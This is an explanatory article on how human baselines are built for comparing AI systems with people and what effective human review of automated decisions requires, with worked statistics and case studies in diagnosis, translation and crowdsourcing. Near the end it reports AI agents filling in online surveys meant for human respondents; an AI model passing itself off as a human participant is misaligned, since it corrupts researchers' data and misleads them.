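# Human baselines for judging AI performance, and what human review of automated decisions requires

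## What a human baseline and a human review are

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people do a task. Researchers and AI developers compare an AI system's result on the same task with this baseline to judge whether the system is worse than people, about as good, or better. In human review, a person checks an automated output and has the power to change or stop it. This review is part of a system's daily operation, as when a caseworker reads a machine's decision on a benefit claim before the letter goes out, or a radiologist corrects a report that an AI system drafted.

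Human baselines and human review both depend on how often people get the task wrong. Anyone who claims that a system beats people is comparing two error rates and needs to have measured both. An organisation deciding whether to keep, drop or rely on a human check also needs the human error rate, because a reviewer who errs more often than the machine can make its results worse by changing them.

### Errors in an invented benefits office

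Suppose a benefits office uses an automated system to decide 10,000 claims a month, and the system gets 400 of them wrong. Its error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them, is 4%, and its accuracy is 96%. Counting errors requires an answer key, the set of answers that scorers treat as correct. The key in this example is perfect, but real keys contain mistakes, especially where experts disagree.

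The 400 errors are of two kinds. In a wrong refusal, an eligible person gets nothing. In a wrong approval, the office pays someone who does not qualify. Say that 9,500 of the month's claimants are eligible and 500 are not, and that the errors fall like this:

| | System approves | System refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 9,200 | 300 (wrong refusals) | 9,500 |
| Ineligible | 100 (wrong approvals) | 400 | 500 |
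| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the standard measures calculated from it. If the system's job is to find ineligible claims, its recall is the share of ineligible claims that it finds, 400 out of 500, or 80%. Its precision is the share of its refusals that are right, 400 out of 700, or 57%. Three in seven refusals therefore go to people who should have had the money, even though the system's accuracy is 96%.

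Accuracy is not very informative here because ineligible claims are rare. A rule that approves everybody would be right on 9,500 of 10,000 claims, or 95%. That is only one point below the system, yet the rule would never find an ineligible claim. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance that is now under review, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives the example of a filter that labels every email as spam. If 90% of the emails are spam, the filter is 90% accurate, but no genuine message gets through. The regulator advises looking at the two kinds of error separately and deciding which to avoid first by how much harm each does. That decision can change the ranking. An office that cared only about wrong refusals would prefer the rule that approves everybody, since it makes none.

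### What a sample can tell the office

In practice the office does not know that 400 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. To find out, it would have to decide every claim again, carefully. Instead, it can draw 500 claims at random and have senior staff work through them. If they find 20 wrong decisions, the estimated error rate is 4%, but a different 500 might easily have contained 14 or 27.

A confidence interval puts a range around such an estimate. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, produces a range containing the true value about 95% of the time. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion in the sample and n is the number of cases. For 20 errors in 500 claims, it runs from 2.3% to 5.7%. Anglin advises against it when samples are small or proportions are near 0 or 1, as they tend to be for good systems.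 The Wilson interval works better in those conditions. Its midpoint is the error rate the office would get by adding about four imaginary cases to the sample, half of them errors, which moves the estimate slightly towards 50%. For the same 500 claims, the Wilson interval runs from 2.6% to 6.1%, or between 260 and 610 wrong decisions a month. With a sample four times as large and the same share of errors, the range would be about half as wide, from 3.2% to 5.0%.

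Recall is estimated only from the ineligible claims, and a random sample of 500 claims contains about 25 of those. If the system refused 20 of the 25, the estimated recall is 80%, with a Wilson interval from 61% to 91%. Measuring a rare kind of error therefore requires a large sample, or one that deliberately includes more of the rare cases, with the estimate corrected for the oversampling.

The interval also depends on what the office wants to know. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to account for chance in which questions were selected for the test. The office needs this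 wider interval because it cares more about next month's claims than about the 500 it sampled. Neither interval accounts for a bad answer key or a change in who applies.

### Measuring the caseworkers

The director now wants to announce that the system is more accurate than the caseworkers who used to decide claims. That comparison requires a human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes how to build one. A large sample of people complete the same tasks as the system under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The framework also calls for evaluators to state the uncertainty around each score, since readers otherwise can't tell whether a gap between the system and the people is meaningful.

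Suppose the office gives 100 claims to its caseworkers, and they get 6 wrong. The director can't yet announce that the system, with its 4% error rate, does better. The Wilson interval for 6 errors in 100 runs from 2.8% to 12.5%, so the caseworkers may make fewer mistakes than the system or three times as many.

The 6% also depends on which people were tested. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that "human level" often misleads for this reason, and because results also depend on how hard the questions were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report the human performance statistics and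 any differences between the human test and the AI test.

These requirements would be routine in educational or psychological testing, but AI evaluation grew out of computer benchmarking. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) defines benchmarking as the comparison of metrics for programs, models or systems, typically with respect to a baseline. Early benchmarks mostly measured how long hardware took to run a fixed computation. Romero and colleagues recount that machine-learning researchers adopted the practice to compare competing methods on one task. The baseline was usually another program, which researchers could rerun on every item and did not have to sample from a population. People are harder to use as a baseline because researchers have to recruit and pay them, and because they get tired and differ from one another.

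### Where the reviewer stands

Human review is one part of what the literature calls human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer's presence alone does not make oversight effective. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching performance drift over many cases and retraining the system.

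The common terms describe the person as in, on or over "the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes each position in one line. The benefits office could use any of the three positions.

- **In the loop**, the person approves each decision. A caseworker signs off all 10,000 claims, and no letter leaves without a signature. At five minutes a claim that is 833 hours of work a month.
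- **On the loop**, the person monitors and intervenes on exceptions. Letters go out by default, and a supervisor watching the queue can hold one back before it does.
- **Over the loop**, the person sets the aims and reviews the totals. A manager might forbid the system to refuse certain kinds of claim, and would read the monthly figures. Seeing 700 refusals where past years suggest 500, the manager would know that something was off, though not which claimants had suffered from it.

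Usage varies, and *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) also uses "human in command", a term from European Union guidelines of 2019, for a person with ultimate authority over the system. The words "in", "on" and "over" don't make clear what separates the positions, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to separate them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process produces no decision without their contribution, and on the loop if they can redirect a process that runs anyway. If a reviewer in the loop is away for a month, the office decides no claims. If the reviewer is on the loop, all 10,000 decisions still go out, including the 400 errors. Baum and Laux treat periodic review and limits set in advance as variants of being on the loop, and these cover most of what others call "over". Neither can correct a claim that the system has already decided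 wrongly, but both can change how it decides later ones.

A person can be required to approve every decision without being an effective check. A caseworker who clicks "approve" 10,000 times without reading is in the loop by this definition, because nothing would go out without those clicks, but Baum and Laux do not count that as oversight.

The idea of the loop comes from engineering. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes how, in the decades after 1940, researchers moved from designing displays and controls to modelling the whole closed loop of communication, decision and control, including the human operator. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with remotely operated underwater vehicles and the human supervision of machines that do part of the work alone. In such a system, sensors send information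 back and instructions go out to motors, so the operator is part of an actual loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that decision systems have no such return path. When a benefits office posts a decision letter, the outcome is not routinely reported back to anyone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find that the phrase "human in the loop" now combines several traditions. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses can become training data.

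Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial processes, observed that automation leaves the operator two general tasks: to monitor that the system is working correctly and, if it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced. To take over, the operator must be able to do the work. For a caseworker who reviews automated decisions, that means being able to decide a claim correctly without the machine, which is the ability a human baseline measures.

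### What review does to the 400 errors

Ben Green, a researcher on governments' use of algorithms whom Wilson and colleagues quote, calls it "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. For the invented office, the assumption comes down to two quantities. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies and corrects. A false override is a reviewer's replacement of a correct output with a wrong one. If reviewers read every claim, with a catch rate c, and falsely override a share f of the 9,600 correct decisions, the number of errors left at the end of the month is

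400 × (1 − c) + 9,600 × f.

Review reduces the total number of errors only if c, the share of errors that reviewers correct, is more than 24 times f, the share of correct decisions that they make wrong. Reviewers who catch half the errors correct 200 claims, but they cancel that gain if they also make 200 correct claims wrong, about 2% of the correct ones. The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. At an error rate of 1%, c has to be more than 99 times f.

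The reviewers could instead ignore the system's answer and decide each claim afresh. This example assumes that they are as likely to err on claims the system got right as on those it got wrong. With a human error rate of 6%, they catch 376 of the 400 errors but wrongly override 576 correct decisions. This leaves 600 errors for the month, 200 more than the system would have made alone. With a human error rate of 3%, the same procedure leaves 300 errors, 100 fewer than the system alone. The office's test of 100 claims is compatible with either rate, so the director cannot tell from it whether the review reduces or increases errors.

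In practice, reviewers usually see the machine's answer before they decide. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, can then lower their catch rate well below what their own skill would allow. It can also reduce false overrides, and a reviewer who overrides only in clear cases may improve on a system that is more accurate than the reviewer is. So the office has to measure the catch rate and the false overrides directly, in addition to the baseline. The baseline shows how well staff decide claims without the machine, but it applies to the reviewers only if the office tested similar staff. If the most experienced caseworkers decided the 100 test claims and new recruits do the monthly review, the 6% figure doesn't apply to the reviewers.

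## Choosing the people who are measured

The benefits office's 6% depended on which caseworkers it tested, and published comparisons also depend on who is tested. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 questions, on topics such as judging one's own knowledge and reading other people's intentions, to three groups of 12 people. IT engineers averaged 66.7 out of 100, PhD students 65.8 and high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8. That was about four points above the high-school students, but the engineers would have beaten it if one of them had scored three points higher. The median model scored 57.9, below all three groups.

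"Human level" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans. Researchers choose among the general public, trained non-specialists, professionals and the best people in a field.

### The general public

In their Google DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues recommend a sample that is demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school degree. They want a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability. They restrict it to adults with this education because they also want to know how systems will perform in real situations, which draw on knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through formal education.

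Their protocol covers ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators calculate the percentage of people in the sample that the system outperforms. They keep the ten percentages separate, as a "cognitive profile", so that a high score for memory doesn't mask a low one for attention. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median person on even one faculty is likely to struggle in some real-world contexts.

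That is a stricter standard than matching a typical person, because a typical person is below the median at some things. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but it is still well under half.

Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on every faculty, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They also consider requiring the system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around the highest score in a sample is hard to quantify.

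### Everyone in the world

Romero and colleagues propose a wider reference, the whole world population. It includes the children and the less-schooled adults whom the DeepMind sample leaves out. Their aim is a common scale for results from different tests. On it, the difficulty level of a question is

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of all people who would answer correctly under exam conditions and B is the base of the logarithm. With base 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of humanity can answer is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can answer is at level 2.

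One example comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. For men, the formula n/P = 140 relates the number of steps per minute, n, to the length of a pace in metres, P. Bernard's pace is 0.80 metres, and the student has to find his walking speed. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he covers 112 × 0.80 = 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. In the PISA sample, 19% got this right. If everyone in the world did as well as these students, the question would be at level 0.72 in base 10. The world's population also includes small children and adults who left school decades ago, so the true share is probably lower. An assumed share of 10% would put the question at level 1, and 5% would put it at level 1.3.

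Nobody has given the question about Bernard's walk to a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues instead ask language models to estimate p. They give the models the question, a description of the students who took the test and those students' success rate, and ask what percentage of people worldwide would succeed, allowing for age, health, access to education and forgetting.

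To check the method, they had the models predict a full sample's known results from those of one subgroup, such as a single country. On ICAR, a set of public-domain reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the actual success rates was between 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates had an average correlation of about 0.83 with the full results, so the models' adjustments may well have made the TIMSS estimates worse.

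The method works much better in some countries than in others. The correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster that includes the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02, or practically no relationship, in a cluster that includes Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues expect better training data and calibration to narrow the gap. For now, the gap is a serious weakness in a scale meant for the whole world, because most people live outside the countries where the method works best.

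The base is uncertain too. Romero and colleagues started from base 10 and found that no single value fits every ability. Their fitted bases range from 1.26 for spatial reasoning to about 32 for "volume", which reflects how long a task takes. Level 5 means that one person in 16 would succeed at the fitted base for quantitative reasoning, 1.74, but only one in about 33 million at the base for volume. A low base also magnifies errors in p. If a model estimates 10% for Bernard's walk and the truth is 5%, the level is off by 0.3 in base 10 but by 1.25 in base 1.74.

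Romero and colleagues acknowledge that a world population, which includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, may be easier for AI to match than educated, healthy adults. They argue that the population only fixes the unit, as the metre does for length, and that researchers can then place any group of people on the scale. This fairly answers the complaint that the world is the wrong comparison group, but the scale still needs an accurate p.

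### Trained non-specialists and professionals

In the 2010s, a much-quoted figure for human performance was an error rate of about 5% on ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs. The figure rested essentially on one trained annotator, so a system that got below 5% had done better than one well-practised person. If one person labels enough photographs, their own error rate can be estimated precisely, but not how much other people differ.

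When professionals are measured, the score depends on which experts the researchers recruit. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, and its hardest subset, Diamond, has 198 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives an accuracy of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI recruited its own PhD experts and found that its o1 model surpassed them. These experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%.

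The two expert figures have since been mixed up. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation page, *GPQA*, attributes an expert baseline of 69.7% to the paper that introduced the test, though the number appears to come from OpenAI's recruits. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard (2026), nine models score between 65% and 69.7%, so whether they exceed "expert level" depends on which figure is used.

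Vals AI explains that the Diamond questions were chosen because the expert validators answered them correctly and no more than one in three non-experts did. The validators' own score on these questions would therefore be close to 100%, and the non-experts' could not be above 33%. Neither 65% nor 34% fits these limits, so both figures probably describe a larger set of questions from which the Diamond ones were picked. A usable expert baseline for Diamond has to come from people who had no part in selecting the questions, as OpenAI's did if its recruits were new to the test.

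Whether the human baseline is 65% or 70% no longer matters for current models, because they beat both. Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. However, OpenAI cautioned in 2024 that beating the baseline did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

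### The best in the field

Some researchers want to know whether a system exceeds the strongest people they can find. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models design AI experiments and interpret the results. It used 24 baseliners, people who attempt a task so that their results can be used in a human baseline. All had research experience directly related to their task, and they had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford.

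Before starting, each human baseliner spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and wrote a short literature review. At least two people then attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt at each became its baseline. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the human baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The preparation and the choice of the best attempt make this a demanding comparison, but how demanding depends on recruitment. With 24 people and eight tasks, each baseline is on average the best of three attempts. The best of ten would usually be better, which would shrink the model's lead. Jaffe and Sherburn say that the result is relative to their baseliners' skill. The interval comes from resampling tasks and runs, so it doesn't account for how much the baselines could have differed with another group of experts.

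Cost limits how far researchers can go in this direction. The 24 human attempts cost about $219,000 in total, or $9,123 each on average, including pay at $119 an hour and computing time.

### Recruiting, screening and paying people

Cheaper samples need more screening. *GAIN* (2026), a test in which participants decide whether to comply with a rule, deviate from it or escalate the matter, recruited crowdworkers aged 23 or older with work experience and excluded students and full-time homemakers. It also included dummy scenarios that told workers which option to pick, to filter out people who weren't reading. Such screening improves the data but also changes the population, so the result describes attentive working adults who take online jobs rather than the general public.

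Pay and other incentives matter because a bored participant's score underestimates what that person can do. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives full credit only to developers who describe how they motivated their participants, and suggests financial rewards for high performance as one way to do this. In tests for dangerous capabilities, weak effort lowers the human baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

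Another shortcut is to recruit through acquaintances. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI systems stay consistent while playing a persona, took its human baseline from a snowball sample, in which participants recruit further participants. Most were in their 20s to 40s, and the sample was skewed towards Korean nationals. Recruiting more people from the same circles would not have corrected that. Even a very large sample can be unrepresentative. Romero and colleagues used ICAR results from nearly 97,000 people in 199 countries, but about three-quarters of them were in the United States and their average age was 26.

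### How many people are enough

Human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust", according to *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The number of people this requires depends on the claim. Suppose a system outperforms half of a random sample, and an evaluator calculates a Wilson interval for the share of the whole population it would outperform. The interval runs from 25% to 75% with 12 people, and from 40% to 60% with 100.

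Claims about the top of human performance require measuring far more people. A system that outperforms 99 of 100 people measured might outperform anywhere from 94.6% to 99.8% of the population, so between one person in 500 and one in 18 could match it. If it outperforms 990 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 98.2% and 99.5%.

A human baseline needs enough people answering each question, however many questions it has. *GAIN* gave each of its 1,200 scenarios to seven crowdworkers and collected 8,400 decisions. That is plenty for an overall average, but one worker's choice moves the human result for any single scenario by 14 percentage points.

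*PICon* used the scores it had collected to decide when to stop recruiting. It recruited people in five waves, to totals of 20, 30, 41, 53 and 63, and after each later wave compared the scores of everyone so far with those of the previous total. No comparison showed a statistically significant difference, and recruitment stopped at 63. This rule is too easy to satisfy. In the last comparison, 53 of the 63 people were in both groups, so a large difference was unlikely however the ten new people scored. The first comparison wasn't significant either, so the same rule would have allowed recruitment to stop at 30. A better rule is to decide beforehand how narrow the confidence interval has to be and recruit until it is that narrow.

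### Representative samples against expert samples

A representative sample of adults is a low baseline for skilled work, because most adults have never done the work. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the skilled non-experts scored 34% with web access. A model that scored 40% would outperform most adults but still be of no use to a chemist. The DeepMind framework has this problem because it counts legal and medical knowledge as parts of memory. A representative sample of 100 adults may include no lawyers, and a system could outperform all 100 on legal questions without knowing enough to advise a client. Burnell and colleagues accept part of this criticism, and say that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system on the workflow in which someone plans to use it.

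Defenders of representative samples can reply that we learn very little about people in general from an expert baseline. The 24 researchers in TasteVal show how well a few specialists design experiments, and a system that loses to them may still do better than nearly everyone else. Romero and colleagues make a similar point about the evaluation group METR, which measures tasks by how long software engineers need to complete them. They find the unit meaningful but the human sample very specific.

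Both arguments are right, but about different claims. Claims about general intelligence need a sample of the general population, while claims about replacing or checking professionals need a sample of those professionals. The choice also matters more for some tasks than others. In AwarenessBench, where most questions call for little specialist training, the engineers and the high-school students differed by only four points, while experts and skilled non-experts differed by about 30 points on GPQA.

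Even within a profession, the baseline can come from typical members or from the best one. The benefits office should test a random selection of the caseworkers who now decide claims, because the director wants to know whether the system would treat claimants better or worse than those caseworkers do. The office's best caseworker might make errors on only 1% of claims, but most claimants never get that caseworker.

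## Giving people and machines the same task

Once the benefits office has chosen its caseworkers, it has to decide how they will work through the test claims. Suppose the system gets each claim as typed text and has the full benefit rules, while the caseworkers get scanned forms without a rulebook and have one afternoon to finish. If the system makes fewer errors, the director can't tell whether it is better at deciding claims or just had an easier test.

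### Conditions that change the score

Instructions and practice often favour the machine. Developers can rewrite a system's instructions many times and keep the wording that scores best, whereas participants usually read theirs once. Developers can also tune a system on similar cases, a form of practice that participants don't get. Preparation can help people too, as the paid reading time in TasteVal probably did.

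Tools and reference works favour whichever side has them, but banning them for both sides disadvantages a caseworker more than a language model. The model has absorbed a great deal of reference material in training, while the caseworker normally looks up an income threshold instead of memorising it.

A tight time limit favours the machine, which can read a claim in seconds. Extra attempts favour whoever gets them. If a system gets 60% of hard claims right on one try, and its tries are independent, at least one of three tries will be right on 94% of them. The office can't fairly compare that 94% with caseworkers who answered once, and it won't get 94% right in practice unless it has a way to pick the right answer. Taking the best of several human attempts, as TasteVal did, favours people.

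The interface can give one side an advantage, since typed text suits a language model and a screen full of menus may suit a person better. Results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 show that a model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. People score lower when they have little motivation, which gives the machine an advantage.

Researchers can compare people and machines fairly in two ways. Giving both identical conditions is better for comparing ability, while letting each work as it normally would is better for predicting results on the job. The two approaches can give very different answers, so readers need to know which one a study used.

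### Microsoft's diagnostic study

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with 21 physicians on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a language model with the full case file revealed only what they asked for. Once the physician or AI system gave a single final diagnosis, another model scored it from 1 to 5 against the published diagnosis, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct.

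The Microsoft AI team had built MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model simulates a panel of five doctors. One simulated doctor, for example, challenges the leading diagnosis, and another looks for cheaper tests. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO got 79.9% of cases right in one configuration, at an average cost of about $2,400 in visits and tests. Its most accurate configuration got 85.5% right, at an average of $7,184. The physicians averaged 19.9%, at $2,963, and the best of them got 41% right.

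The physicians started from the same text as the AI systems, put their questions to the same gatekeeping model and had no time limit. But Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information, because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer, and because the study was meant to measure what physicians could do by themselves. The researchers acknowledge that physicians ordinarily consult guidelines, textbooks and colleagues.

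The choice of physicians also favoured the AI system. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and doctors in these roles would refer many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases, and they ask whether an AI system should be compared with one physician or with a hospital-like team.

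Several smaller differences also favored MAI-DxO. The team developed it on 248 earlier cases from the same series, while the physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right. The configuration that scored 85.5% ran several panels in parallel and selected the best diagnosis. The team also asked the physicians to complete as many cases as they could, which may have encouraged them to hurry. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours for a typical total of 36 cases.

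The AI systems' main scores also cover all 304 cases, while the physicians' cover only the 56 most recent. This difference can't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on the 56. The panel and the parallel runs don't explain much of it either. With a minimal prompt and no panel, o3 got 78.6% right, and the older GPT-4o got 49.3%, more than the best physician.

Nori et al. didn't test physicians who had access to references, colleagues or specialists, so we can't tell from this study how much these would have helped. To match MAI-DxO, the physicians would have had to become four times as accurate. That is a lot to expect from a search engine, but less so from a team that includes the right specialist. A fairer test could include specialist teams and use unpublished cases, so that physicians could look things up without finding the answer.

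The study supports only the claim that, on cases a journal had selected for their difficulty, the AI systems did far better than generalists who worked alone and from memory. It doesn't show how the two would compare in an ordinary clinic. None of the patients was healthy or had a benign condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the AI systems or the generalists would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

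### Translations judged one sentence at a time

Scoring conditions can also favour one side. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowdworkers scored both sets of translations one sentence at a time, and "parity" meant that the difference between the two sets' scores was not statistically significant.

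A professional translator reads the whole article and can keep names and terms consistent, whereas the system translated each sentence separately. Raters who see only single sentences can't reward that consistency, which favours the machine. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested how much this mattered. They showed professional translators the same human and machine translations, either as single sentences or as whole articles, and asked which better expressed the meaning of the Chinese.

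Raters preferred the human translation in 86 of the 189 single-sentence judgements that weren't ties (46%), a difference from an even split that chance could explain. For whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178 (58%), which was statistically significant. The raters were professionals in both conditions, so the change came from the context they saw rather than their expertise. In one six-sentence article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car".

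When asked which text was better English, the raters significantly preferred the human version even for single sentences. So the 2018 parity result depended on both what raters were asked and how much of the text they saw.

In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues identified two more conditions that had helped the machine. One was that half of the Chinese source texts had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler, which should make it easier for a machine to translate. The other was the choice of raters. Two professional translators rated the human version significantly above Microsoft's, while three language-technology researchers saw a smaller gap that wasn't significant. Five raters are too few to say much about professionals and non-professionals in general, but the result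 fits earlier evidence that crowdworkers are more accepting of machine translations.

Showing raters the whole document may not be enough to make them penalize inconsistency. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026), ten professional translators scored English-to-Korean translations. Some documents came from a single system, while others combined segments from different systems, which made them inconsistent. The consistent documents averaged 86.1 and the inconsistent ones 86.9.

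Readers could tell the difference. In a separate check, three raters had to say which of two passages was the work of a single translator, and they picked the consistent one in 87.3% of trials. But under the scoring method, raters score each segment and the scores are averaged, so they have nowhere to record that the segments don't fit together. The professionals in the 2018 experiment had instead chosen between two whole articles, so they could consider consistency.

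Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2018. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a large annual comparison in which the human translations made the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. The comparison used professional annotators and whole documents, so the result can't be explained by judging sentences in isolation. However, for all but two of the language pairs, the organisers used the method that Kim and colleagues tested, which may have left inconsistency unrecorded.

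The choice of texts can also favour people. For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 texts, images, recordings and videos that leading models struggle to translate. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine Czech word for "nurses", even though the record shows that they are men, while the human translator got it right. Contributors chose these items because machines fail on them, so a human lead on the benchmark wouldn't show that people translate better in general. Zouhar and colleagues say that the benchmark isn't meant to estimate the quality a typical user gets.

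### When the people being measured use AI

Physicians in a supervised study may well obey a ban on chatbots, but it is harder to know whether anonymous online participants do. Suppose people working alone would score 60% on a test and a chatbot would score 90%. If 8% of the participants secretly submit the chatbot's answers, the measured human baseline rises only to 62%. If 80% do, it rises to 84%, and the researchers are mostly comparing one AI system with another.

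Those two shares are close to what Xu and Malkin (2026) found on two recruitment platforms in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something into every open-ended question, or who said they had used AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) in the standard version of the survey on Prolific, and 41 of 49 (84%) on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

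Neither figure is exact. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. Their method would flag someone who drafted every answer in a word processor and miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answers. The Prolific sample had only 50 people, so the Wilson interval for its figure runs from 3% to 19%. In the Mechanical Turk sample, about 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. Still, the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

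AI use doesn't always raise the human score. On a multiple-choice reading comprehension question, 67% of the flagged participants were right, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them, so some flagged participants may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest at random. A contaminated baseline can be too high or too low, so researchers can't correct it by assuming the error runs in one direction.

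Simple measures to stop participants from using AI have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the share flagged for using it fell from 8% to zero, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. They estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may have used AI anyway, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

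Asking for human answers deterred some AI agents that can fill in a survey by themselves. In tests in February 2026, the Claude agent completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys but none of the 30 that included this request. Perplexity's agent completed 21 of the ordinary surveys and 7 of the others, and Google's Gemini agent refused both kinds.

Such agents are a different problem from people who get help from a chatbot. Sean Westwood had warned that AI could threaten online survey research as a whole, and in *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse him of conflating the two. They argue that an agent can complete one survey from a link much more easily than it can maintain an account on a platform that tracks devices and past behaviour. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they aren't disinterested. The journal *PNAS* rejected the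 reply in May 2026.

Their point about agents has some independent support. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found that 11% to 16% were automated on Mechanical Turk, and 1% or less everywhere else. The automated respondents it detected looked more like old-fashioned bots than agents built on language models. Differences in quality between the platforms' human respondents had several times the effect of agents or AI-assisted answers. When collecting a human baseline, the choice of platform therefore matters more than defences against agents, at least for now.

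Researchers are aware that participants use AI, but many don't know what to do about it. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some cases. Nine of the 155 reported using AI to fill in the survey itself.

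Among the 44 researchers, the most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Fast completion may be a poor sign, because the flagged participants in Xu and Malkin's surveys took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Six of the researchers kept the suspect answers and treated them like the rest. A human baseline depends on genuinely human answers, and for such studies Velutharambath and colleagues suggest considering a laboratory or a supervised online session, although these cost more.

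### Developers who won't work without AI

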